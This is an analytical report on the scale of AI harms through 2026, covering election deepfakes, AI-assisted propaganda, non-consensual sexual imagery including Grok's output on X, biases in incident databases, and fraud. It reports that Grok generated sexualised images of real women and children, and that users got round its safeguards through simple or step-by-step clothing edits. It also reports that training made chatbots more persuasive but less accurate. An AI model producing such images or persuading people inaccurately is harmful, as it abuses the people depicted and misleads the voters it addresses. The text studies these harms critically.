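A single fake can reach a huge audience. Engagement in the collection of Postiglione and colleagues peaked at 79.9 million views on July 21, the day Biden left the race. One post like that could matter more than the other 230 combined, but a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and the viewer may have laughed at it, disbelieved it or scrolled past.

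Small effects can also decide close elections. Suppose one voter in ten hears a fake recording, and one in twenty of those switches to the other candidate as a result. Only 0.5% of all voters have changed their minds, but the gap between the candidates moves by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. None of the counts could show this shift, because they would include the recording only as one viral fake.

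Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as results that differed from the polls. This is a good argument against a large last-minute swing but a weaker one against gradual persuasion. If voters changed their minds in September, the October polls would record their new opinions and the result would match. Polls also miss by a few points for ordinary reasons, which could hide a small effect. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence excludes strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

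Simon and Altay, like the Princeton researchers, had argued before the 2024 elections that fears about AI were exaggerated, so both groups had an interest in being proved right. But the counts come from many organisations, and some people who had expected the opposite came to agree with them. Simon and Altay quote an expert working group whose participants all admitted at the end of the year that they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role.

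There are also reasons to think most of the fakes had little influence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but the people who seek it out mostly believe its message already and have limited time for it, so more supply means more competition for the same readers. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, similarly told the British Parliament that people who consumed political deepfakes often already agreed with them. He found no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected results in 2024.

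Stockwell found other harms, which a researcher would miss by checking only whether a fake changed the winner. Some users could no longer tell whether election material was genuine. One British candidate's profile picture looked edited, which led to online abuse and a false rumour that he did not exist. People also made sexual deepfakes of women politicians, which Stockwell thought might discourage women from standing.

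He also thought local elections might be more vulnerable than national ones. Voters may know less about local candidates and be more open to persuasion, and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Nearly all the counts are of national elections, so even perfect counts would not show whether he was right.

In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Harris, Donald Trump and their running mates, according to Clegg, who presented this as part of the company's effort to prevent election deepfakes. The figure is a poor measure of how many deceptions Meta stopped, because it includes requests for harmless cartoons and could include many attempts by the same person. Still, it means that the number of fakes in circulation is not the number people would have made without restrictions. It doesn't establish how far precautions and warnings explain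 the low counts.

The counts also all stop by the end of 2024, so they are weak evidence about later elections, including the US midterms of November 2026. The argument about demand should still apply, because better software does not give voters more time or make them more gullible. The argument that AI content was rare and often crude is less likely to hold, since the tools had two more years to improve.

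### Propaganda that did not need to deceive

Most of these researchers were looking for fakes meant to fool people. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues instead asked what people who work in politics and online media were using AI for. They interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In both places they spoke to what they call defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also to creators, including influencers and political consultants.

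The defenders had expected mainly hostile deceptions but saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether they flattered or attacked the candidate and whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden. They used "deepfake" only for attacks that hid the use of AI, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the candidate | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
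| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roasts", such as a video filter that mocks a candidate | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to add controversial remarks |

Creators in India often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said he had made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that people would know it was not real. He thought people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was genuine. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency in 2024 after campaigning with a cuddly AI-generated cartoon of himself. Labeling the cartoon "made with AI" would not have changed its appeal.

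Fear of the law was one reason for this openness. Indian creators worried about defamation cases and arrests. Influencers also had reputations to protect, and several had built businesses on accounts that a scandal could have made worthless. These pressures are weaker for anonymous accounts and people operating from abroad. Daepp and colleagues think legal and reputational constraints explain the shortage of political deepfakes better than cost or technical difficulty, because campaigns could get around technical barriers by running open models themselves and paying influencers to spread the results.

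Propagandists also used generative AI to reword or tailor messages that did not portray a candidate. In "AIPasta", an operator has a language model reword the same message hundreds of times. Propagandists used to copy and paste identical posts, which fact-checkers and spam filters could easily spot. One Indian influencer said ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than a hired writer, so a paid campaign no longer looked like spam. "Precision propaganda" adapts messages to a narrow audience, for example through videos with imagery chosen to suit viewers' caste and occupation.

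AI made influence operations more efficient by letting a small team work in languages it did not speak and turn written messages into videos, which fact-checkers find harder to trace. In Taiwan, defenders had long identified Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones. AI removes many of those mistakes. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued fluently with Taiwanese people in Chinese and with Americans in English.

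This is a serious objection to estimating the cost of fakes one at a time, as Kapoor and Narayanan did. A hired actor can impersonate a president for a few hundred dollars, but one person can't write a thousand different comments in six languages overnight. The counts can also miss an operation that spreads its message over a thousand posts. If each post has only a few readers, none goes viral and fact-checkers may never see any of them.

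The interviews show that propaganda creators found AI useful, but they don't establish whether the propaganda worked. Creators have an interest in describing their methods as effective, and Daepp and colleagues did not interview any in Taiwan. Meta's evidence is less alarming. The company removed about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024, and Clegg reported that generative AI had given such networks only "incremental" gains in productivity. Meta could still find them because it looks for coordinated behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts, rather than particular content. In September 2024, US intelligence agencies similarly judged that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

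### Can AI change how people vote?

Decades of research on campaigns give reason to doubt that AI-made media swayed elections. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In a later experiment, eight months of online advertising to 2 million voters produced small differences in turnout. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

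If professional campaigns with billions of dollars struggle to change votes, an amateur with an image generator is unlikely to do much better. This is probably the best reason to think that the AI content of 2024 had small effects. But the experiments on campaigning tested ordinary messages, which voters recognise as campaigning and the other side can answer. Their results may not apply to a fabricated recording of a crime released two days before a vote, which is more like a sudden scandal.

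AIPasta might work differently, by making an opinion look more popular than it is. Daepp and colleagues cite experiments by Saloni Dash and others in which people were significantly more likely to see a real consensus in reworded messages than in identical copies. The effect is on what people think others believe, which may or may not influence their vote.

Chatbots challenge the older findings more, because they can answer a voter's particular objections. In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. People talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and their stated preferences moved towards that candidate more than they usually do after political advertisements. In *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported tests of many language models on people in Britain.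 Training and instructing a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These experiments are better evidence about persuasion than any count of deepfakes, because the researchers could compare people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who had not. But the conditions differed from those of a real election. Participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to finish the conversation, whereas a voter can simply close the window. A preference stated in a survey may also fade before polling day. Simon and Altay, who wrote before these results came out, acknowledged early evidence that AI conversations shape attitudes but expected friends, family and the news to limit the effect.

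Every count made in 2024 would have missed an effect of this kind, because researchers and fact-checkers were looking for posts that many people had seen. Normally only one person sees a conversation with a chatbot.

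## Who has been targeted with AI-made sexual images, and on what scale?

The 96% figure that Vice quoted in 2019 came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed software for detecting deepfakes. In June and July of that year, its researchers counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018, and 96% of them were pornographic. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) report in *The State of Deepfakes* that everyone they identified in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman. In the non-pornographic YouTube deepfakes they analysed, 61% of the people were men.

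The 96% figure depends heavily on where the researchers looked. They searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and used Google to find sites dedicated to deepfake pornography. The dedicated sites supplied 13,254 of the videos and the popular ones another 802. For other kinds of deepfake, they checked YouTube channels that specialised in them and ran keyword searches on Vimeo, Dailymotion and LiveLeak. They did not search Facebook, Twitter or WhatsApp, so the count included the whole catalogues of dedicated pornography sites but missed fake political speeches that appeared only on those three platforms.

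The 96% figure is pornography's share of the deepfake videos on the sites Deeptrace searched. Its share of all deepfake videos may well have been lower, but was probably still a large majority. Deeptrace found only about 600 non-pornographic videos, and it would have had to miss more than 13,000 others for pornography's share to fall to half. It must also have missed sexual videos that people shared privately.

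The finding about women has a narrower basis. Ajder and colleagues took names from the pages and titles of videos on five of the dedicated sites, then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender, nationality and profession. By this method, 99% of the people in the videos worked in entertainment, and South Korean pop singers alone made up a quarter. But the lookup works best for well-known people. A fake of somebody's colleague would be missing from these percentages if she had no Wikidata entry. The count is good evidence that the celebrities on these sites were women, but it can't show how many private people were targets. It also left out still pictures, the only kind DeepNude produced.

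Later figures from commercial sources need the same caution. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit, cites a 2023 report by the commercial website Home Security Heroes for the claims that deepfake content has grown by 550% since 2019 and that 99% of it targets women and girls. A researcher who searches more sites than Deeptrace did will find more videos, even if nobody has made new ones. The 99% probably refers only to pornographic deepfakes, since Deeptrace found many men in deepfakes on YouTube.

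### From film stars to classmates

DeepNude had an audience far beyond the forums where people made celebrity videos. Its website received 545,162 visits in June 2019 and the app had 95,464 active users, although it launched only on June 23. Those numbers come from an advertisement for the sale of the business, so the sellers had a reason to inflate them. An anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for the business in July. By then other people were distributing copies, and two new websites offered versions advertised as improved, one for as little as $1 a photo.

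The older forums kept growing too, but their users seem to have made many videos of the same people. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, an average of about 11 per person. Nudification tools appeal to a different customer, who wants one picture of somebody he knows. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes".

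Some of those customers were school students. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* mentions cases from a single year that targeted high school girls in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and notes that school officials responded in very different ways. News stories like these show that such abuse happens in ordinary schools, but not how common it is, because cases that schools handle quietly don't reach the news.

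Children's own reports give a slightly better idea. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, runs Report Remove, a service where under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Guardian, children have made 420 reports so far in 2026 about images they believed were faked or altered, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. These numbers are small for a country of Britain's size, but a child can only make a report if they know that the image exists, know about the service and are willing to tell a stranger.

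### Asking the public

A survey can reach victims whose images never appear on a public website. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. Of these adults, 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. The highest rates were in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). In the whole sample, 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to someone else.

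Unexpectedly, men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made such a video of them. They were also more likely to report threats, but reports of sharing did not differ significantly. Umbach and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is sexual extortion, or "sextortion", in which a blackmailer threatens to publish an intimate image. Earlier research had found it more common among men than among heterosexual women, and if the victim pays, the blackmailer may never publish anything that researchers could count. The other is that the actresses and singers who feature heavily on the pornography sites rarely answer surveys.

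The first explanation has some support from Britain, where boys account for 95% of under-18s' reports of sextortion, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. That figure covers real images as well as fake ones. Another possibility is that some respondents answered carelessly, which matters a great deal when an experience is rare. If one person in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, those mistakes would make up almost half of the 2.2%. If men were more careless than women, that would account for part of the gap between them.

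However, the survey is more likely to have undercounted victims than overcounted them. Respondents who reported an altered image were asked whether it was a video, and only those who said yes were asked whether it was a deepfake. A woman whose colleague had put her holiday photograph through a nudification site would not have been counted. Nor would someone victimised only at school, because the questions covered experiences since the age of 18. Many victims also never find out. One Danish woman told the researchers that it was hard not to wonder whether it had already happened to her.

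Even so, deepfakes were a small part of image-based sexual abuse in 2023. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier survey in Australia, New Zealand and Britain in which about a third of respondents had experienced some form of it. They expected the deepfake rates to rise as the tools became easier to use. The 2.2% figure is best read as an early measurement, since 2023 was well before Grok could edit photographs on X.

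### Images of children

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Because the 40% increase compares six months with twelve, the monthly average nearly tripled. According to InternetUA, girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, and most of the images showed children aged 7 to 13.

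This count excludes videos, which the IWF also found in growing numbers. It includes only images that the IWF's analysts found and had time to assess, so the number in circulation must be higher. It also doesn't measure how many children were depicted, because one child can appear in many images and some AI-made images show a child who does not exist.

In the United States, companies and members of the public report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports, however, were not about AI-made abuse imagery.

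Amazon sent 1.1 million of the reports after scanning material it had collected to train its AI models. It reports that it scanned billions of pieces of publicly available content and removed 1,098,047 instances of possible abuse material before training. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, Bloomberg reported that all 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year concerned known images of real victims. Amazon stated that none of them concerned AI-generated material. Their only connection to generative AI was that Amazon had planned to train a model on the data it scanned. NCMEC's *The work never stops* adds that Amazon's reports contained no actionable information, so the police could do little with them.

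About 400,000 reports remain. These are not all reports of images either, because NCMEC includes chats and other activity in which AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way". More than 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, more than 30,000 involved users who had tried to generate it, and another 12,000 concerned training data. The 7,000 figure is much closer than 1.5 million to what most people would understand by "AI-made child abuse images", though a single report can cover many files. Some of the growth since 2023 probably also came from companies starting to look for such material, as Amazon did.

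### Members of Congress

In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for the names and nicknames of every member of the US Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual imagery depicting 25 women and one man. The Markup reports that those 25 were nearly 16% of the women in Congress. Younger members were more likely to be targets, while party and region made no difference.

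Several pages can mention the same video, so the number of members targeted is more useful than the number of mentions. The study also put women's risk at 70 times that of men, but it found only one man, and finding a second would have halved the ratio. Women's risk would still have been far higher than men's, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

The researchers told each member's office what they had found, and most of the imagery soon disappeared from the sites. They could not explain why, but said that a woman without a congressional office would be very unlikely to get the same response. Nina Jankowicz, who founded the organisation, learned of deepfakes of herself in 2023 from a Google Alert. She said that such videos continue to spread even when the victim makes a copyright claim against the person who first posted them.

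### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI had allowed sexual content on Grok's own website for months before the chatbot began to edit photographs on X. In August 2025, the company introduced a "Spicy Mode" there for adult material, including full nudity. On X, requests such as "put her in a bikini" became more frequent during December. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for having generated sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.

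On December 31, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Requests then soared. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok's account posted. They found more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Users often made these requests where the person pictured could see them. In a sample of 50,000 posts from December 25 to January 1, AI Forensics found that 95% of those mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be male. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself replied, "I didn't give you my permission". Simple instructions were enough to get round Grok's safeguards.

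Some requests seem to have had more to do with cruelty than with sex. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes an image that put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis on January 7. In another, Grok added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. Other users targeted children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a girl's "before-school selfie" that someone had Grok alter to show her in a bikini. The altered image was still on X on January 15.

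X restricted the feature in two stages. On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, since verified users had accounted for only 22% of them before, but AI Forensics fairly objected that X had turned the abuse into a paid service instead of stopping it. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that requests to show people in bikinis mostly stopped working after that, although Grok still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

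Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue in private. The IWF found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material was still available on Grok. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who had been targeted, sued xAI that month, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). A European Union ban on nudification tools took effect in December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

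### Three million or 1.8 million?

The larger of the two main estimates comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days from December 29, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 101 of those probably showed children. At those rates, the 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children.

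CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, without looking at what users had asked for. It therefore counted an edited photograph of a real woman the same as a picture of an invented woman in swimwear, or one that somebody had requested of herself. The total measures how much sexualised material Grok produced, so the number of images made without consent must be lower.

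Many accounts have dropped this distinction. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum. The sample contained only 101 such images, so the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 even if every image was classified correctly. CCDH also used its own definition of "sexualised", so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

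Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure, 1.8 million, because they left out men and children and covered nine days instead of 11. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find images containing women and the other to judge whether those images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the gap between them doesn't measure the uncertainty in either.

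Neither estimate establishes how many people were depicted, because a user could ask for several versions of the same image and each counted as a new one. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected about 500 posts, and that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. This sample is small and may not be typical, so it does not support an estimate for all 3 million images, but it suggests that sexualising real people was a common use of the feature.

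### What continued after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied how people used Grok after both limits were in place. X had refused their request for research data, so they used ten accounts of their own to collect about 2 million public conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones where Grok had fulfilled a request for synthetic intimate imagery. A researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526.

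That is 3.05% of the conversations with images, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The share is far below the 65% that CCDH found in January, but the two studies counted very different things.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
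| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone, real or invented | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse had declined. AI Forensics provides better evidence because it used the same measure twice. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% by January 13 and 14. The restrictions therefore probably reduced the abuse on X considerably, but they did not end it. Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout the five weeks, and on one day these cases made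 up about 6% of image conversations.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts made a fifth of the requests. Suspending those nine would not have been difficult, although their owners could have opened new accounts. The most common request, in 60% of cases, was to make someone's clothing more revealing, and most users didn't ask for nudity outright. They often asked for changes in small steps, such as opening a button or making a dress transparent. A filter that checks only for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these requests.

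Of the people targeted, 80.9% appeared feminine. This figure is reliable because the model's judgement of gender presentation matched human checks 99.5% of the time. Deeptrace, by contrast, had found no men among the targets. Donald Trump was the third most frequent named target, after Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney, and Musk was also on the list. One user wanted Trump in a bunny costume, possibly as mockery, so the targeting of men may include more jokes than the targeting of women.

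Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, content creators 25.1%, celebrities 23.9% and politicians 5.3%. These figures are much less reliable, because the model assigned the correct role only 52% of the time. It often confused private people with content creators, and human annotators also found the two hard to distinguish using a photograph and a profile. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7% as a conservative estimate because some people in other categories may have been private. But the model may also have labelled some minor influencers as private. Private people were probably a substantial minority of the targets in these public conversations. Their share may be higher in Grok's app or on nudification sites, where nobody else sees the request.

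### What victims describe

Interviews can show what the abuse does to a person, whereas in a count of images, a crude edit of a pop star and a fake nude that a whole school has seen are equal. Research published in 2021 by Clare McGlynn and others drew on interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. As Fontana and colleagues summarise it, the harm went beyond immediate distress to include social rupture, isolation and a sense of existential threat. Umbach and colleagues cite other research that found damage to victims' mental health and careers, and a reluctance to engage with other people online and in person.

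This research mostly concerns real intimate images, and an AI-made image may not always cause the same degree of harm. Umbach and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate acts on a scale from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). Sharing a real intimate image without consent scored only 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person. Most respondents had experienced neither. Few people believed the fake video of Rana Ayyub, but she still could not work for months, which is a reason to doubt that a fake is necessarily easier to live with.

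Interview studies also cannot establish the average harm, because people who agree to be interviewed know about the images and were probably affected enough to want to discuss them. Someone who never discovers that a stranger has made a fake of them has been wronged, on Benn's account of consent, but may suffer no distress. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the harm described in interviews by 3 million images.

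Trying to get an image removed can add to a victim's distress. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that victims who reported intimate images to online platforms faced an opaque, hostile and often ineffective process.

Some of the harm affects women who do not appear in any image. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a race for the Virginia legislature after a Republican operative shared sexual recordings of her and her husband with the Washington Post. In the following months, young women told her that the fear of someone using intimate images against them had deterred them from running for office. The recordings of Gibson were real, but fakes could cause the same fear.

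## Did these harms dominate, or does that depend on how harm is counted?

Sexual images easily outnumber election fakes. Grok alone produced about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, though not all of them showed real people, while the widest search for election incidents found 215 in a year. But "dominated" could also mean that sexual abuse made up most reported incidents, hurt the most people, cost the most money or did the most damage to each victim. On some of these measures, the other main candidates are AI-assisted fraud and chatbot conversations that families blame for suicides.

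### Reported incidents

Researchers often start comparing AI harms with an incident database, a public collection of reported harms built mostly from news stories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined two of these, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out a third, run by the OECD, because software compiles it and it defines an incident more broadly.

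Two members of the Carnegie Mellon University team recorded the kind of output, the people harmed, the type of harm and the causes for each incident. They practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They could record up to two types of harm and two groups of victims per incident, and as many causes as applied.

Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, or 40%. Problems with how developers had collected and used data came next, with 86. Malicious use includes disinformation, fraud, defamation and security threats as well as sexual images, so the 198 incidents were not all sexual abuse.

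Among types of harm, Li and colleagues recorded impersonation or identity theft 108 times, political manipulation or interference 95 times, financial loss 52 times and sexualisation 46 times. Sexualisation appeared in about 9% of the incidents, less than half as often as political manipulation or interference.

Two of the coding rules probably favoured political harms. When a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if that had been the wrong decision. For a political fake with no known effect, the worst case might be that it misled a whole electorate. And when an incident involved more than two types of harm, the coders kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. That rule could have led them to leave out sexualisation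 when coding, say, a sexual deepfake of a politician.

Li and colleagues also found that most incidents harmed third parties rather than the system's users. Individuals, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake, were the largest group of third parties, followed by society as a whole. But an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found that most harmed the user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, since a study of speech generators also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user. However, the earlier analysis used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

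Li and colleagues argue that this pattern weakens accountability. Users get the benefits and take little of the risk, while the people they harm have only slow, indirect remedies, so developers have little reason to protect those people. But society also counts as a third party, so a fake recording of a candidate supports the finding as much as a fake nude does. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether sexual abuse mattered more than election deception.

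Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) also ranked politics above sexual abuse in *Generative AI Misuse*. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by method and apparent goal. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%) and scams and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for 6%.

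The figure for harassment understates sexual abuse, because Marchal and colleagues divided sexual images among several goals. They put nudification services and the sale of celebrity pornography under making money, and fake nudes of high school students under harassment. Across all goals, 31 of the 249 entries in their breakdown (12%) are for sexual images of adults or children. That is twice the share for harassment and not far behind scams, which have 43 entries without the sexual ones, but less than half the 65 entries for opinion manipulation.

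Each entry pairs a method with a goal, so a propaganda campaign that used both fake accounts and cloned voices would count twice. Opinion manipulation also covers much more than elections, including a fake broadcast in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law.

### Why private harms go missing

Both datasets depend heavily on what journalists and others choose to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

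The losses from each filter multiply. If political fakes had a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and fake nudes of private people had a 50% chance, about 53% of the political fakes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the nudes. Fake nudes could then be 30 times as common as political fakes and still appear slightly less often in the database.

Those percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Someone who fakes a recording of a candidate usually wants the public to hear it, and fact-checkers and the candidate's staff are listening for fakes. A man who nudifies a colleague's photograph may show it to nobody, or only to a few friends. If the colleague finds out, she may not want a reporter to write about it.

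Journalists are also more likely to cover events that are surprising or controversial, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). People submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language media. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports increase when AI attracts more public attention, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. For example, a case of fake nudes at a high school probably won't make national news after hundreds of similar cases, even if the first did.

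*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. An anonymous nudification site is likely to get less scrutiny than a product from Google or OpenAI. Children are at a further disadvantage because they rarely speak to the press or go to court themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every one had reached the databases through someone else, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator.

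Even when a dataset includes private victims, one entry can represent any number of them. Marchal and colleagues cite a news story about the soaring popularity of nudification apps. A story like that is one media report, no matter how many women the apps' customers have targeted.

The search terms may have made a difference too. For their manual search, Marchal and colleagues used several words for deception, including "false" and "fake", but none for sex or nudity. The effect may have been small, though, because the list also included "deepfake", "abuse" and "victim", which would have caught many stories about sexual images.

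Other biases can lead to overcounting. Li and colleagues think deepfake impersonations may be overreported because they are sensational, as sexual deepfakes of film stars are. Underreporting is therefore worst for victims who are not publicly known.

### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest official US figures on AI-related crime. In 2025, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints. The people who made them reported losing $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

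Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, from 4,356 complaints. Fraudsters use AI-generated videos of celebrities or chief executives to endorse fake investments. They also use chatbots to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with potential victims. Another $30 million came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or colleague and asks for a payment.

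Voice cloning accounts for a smaller share of financial losses than its notoriety might suggest. The FBI put losses from "distress" scams, in which the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble and sends money, at just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of the AI-related total, though cloned voices also appear in investment and business scams. A single corporate fraud can cost far more, as in a case Marchal and colleagues describe, where a finance worker sent criminals $25 million after a video call with AI-made fakes of several colleagues.

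Complainants aged 60 or over lost the most. They made 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported $352 million, or 39%, of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Those aged 17 or under made 355 complaints and lost about $356 each. The FBI breaks the complaints down by age but not by sex, so its figures can't show whether AI-assisted fraud affects women more than men.

The total of $893 million may be too low because, as the FBI points out, many victims do not realise how much AI a scam involved. It may also overstate the losses AI caused, since a fraudster who used a chatbot to write better emails might have succeeded without it. Besides fraud, the complaints included 1,764 about extortion and 763 about harassment or stalking, and some of these probably involved fake sexual images.

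The Consumer Federation of America, which tried to correct for unreported losses, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate and the federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. The federation appears to have used the same multiplier for all three, so the $6.3 billion is not separate evidence about how often AI fraud goes unreported.

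### Harm to chatbot users

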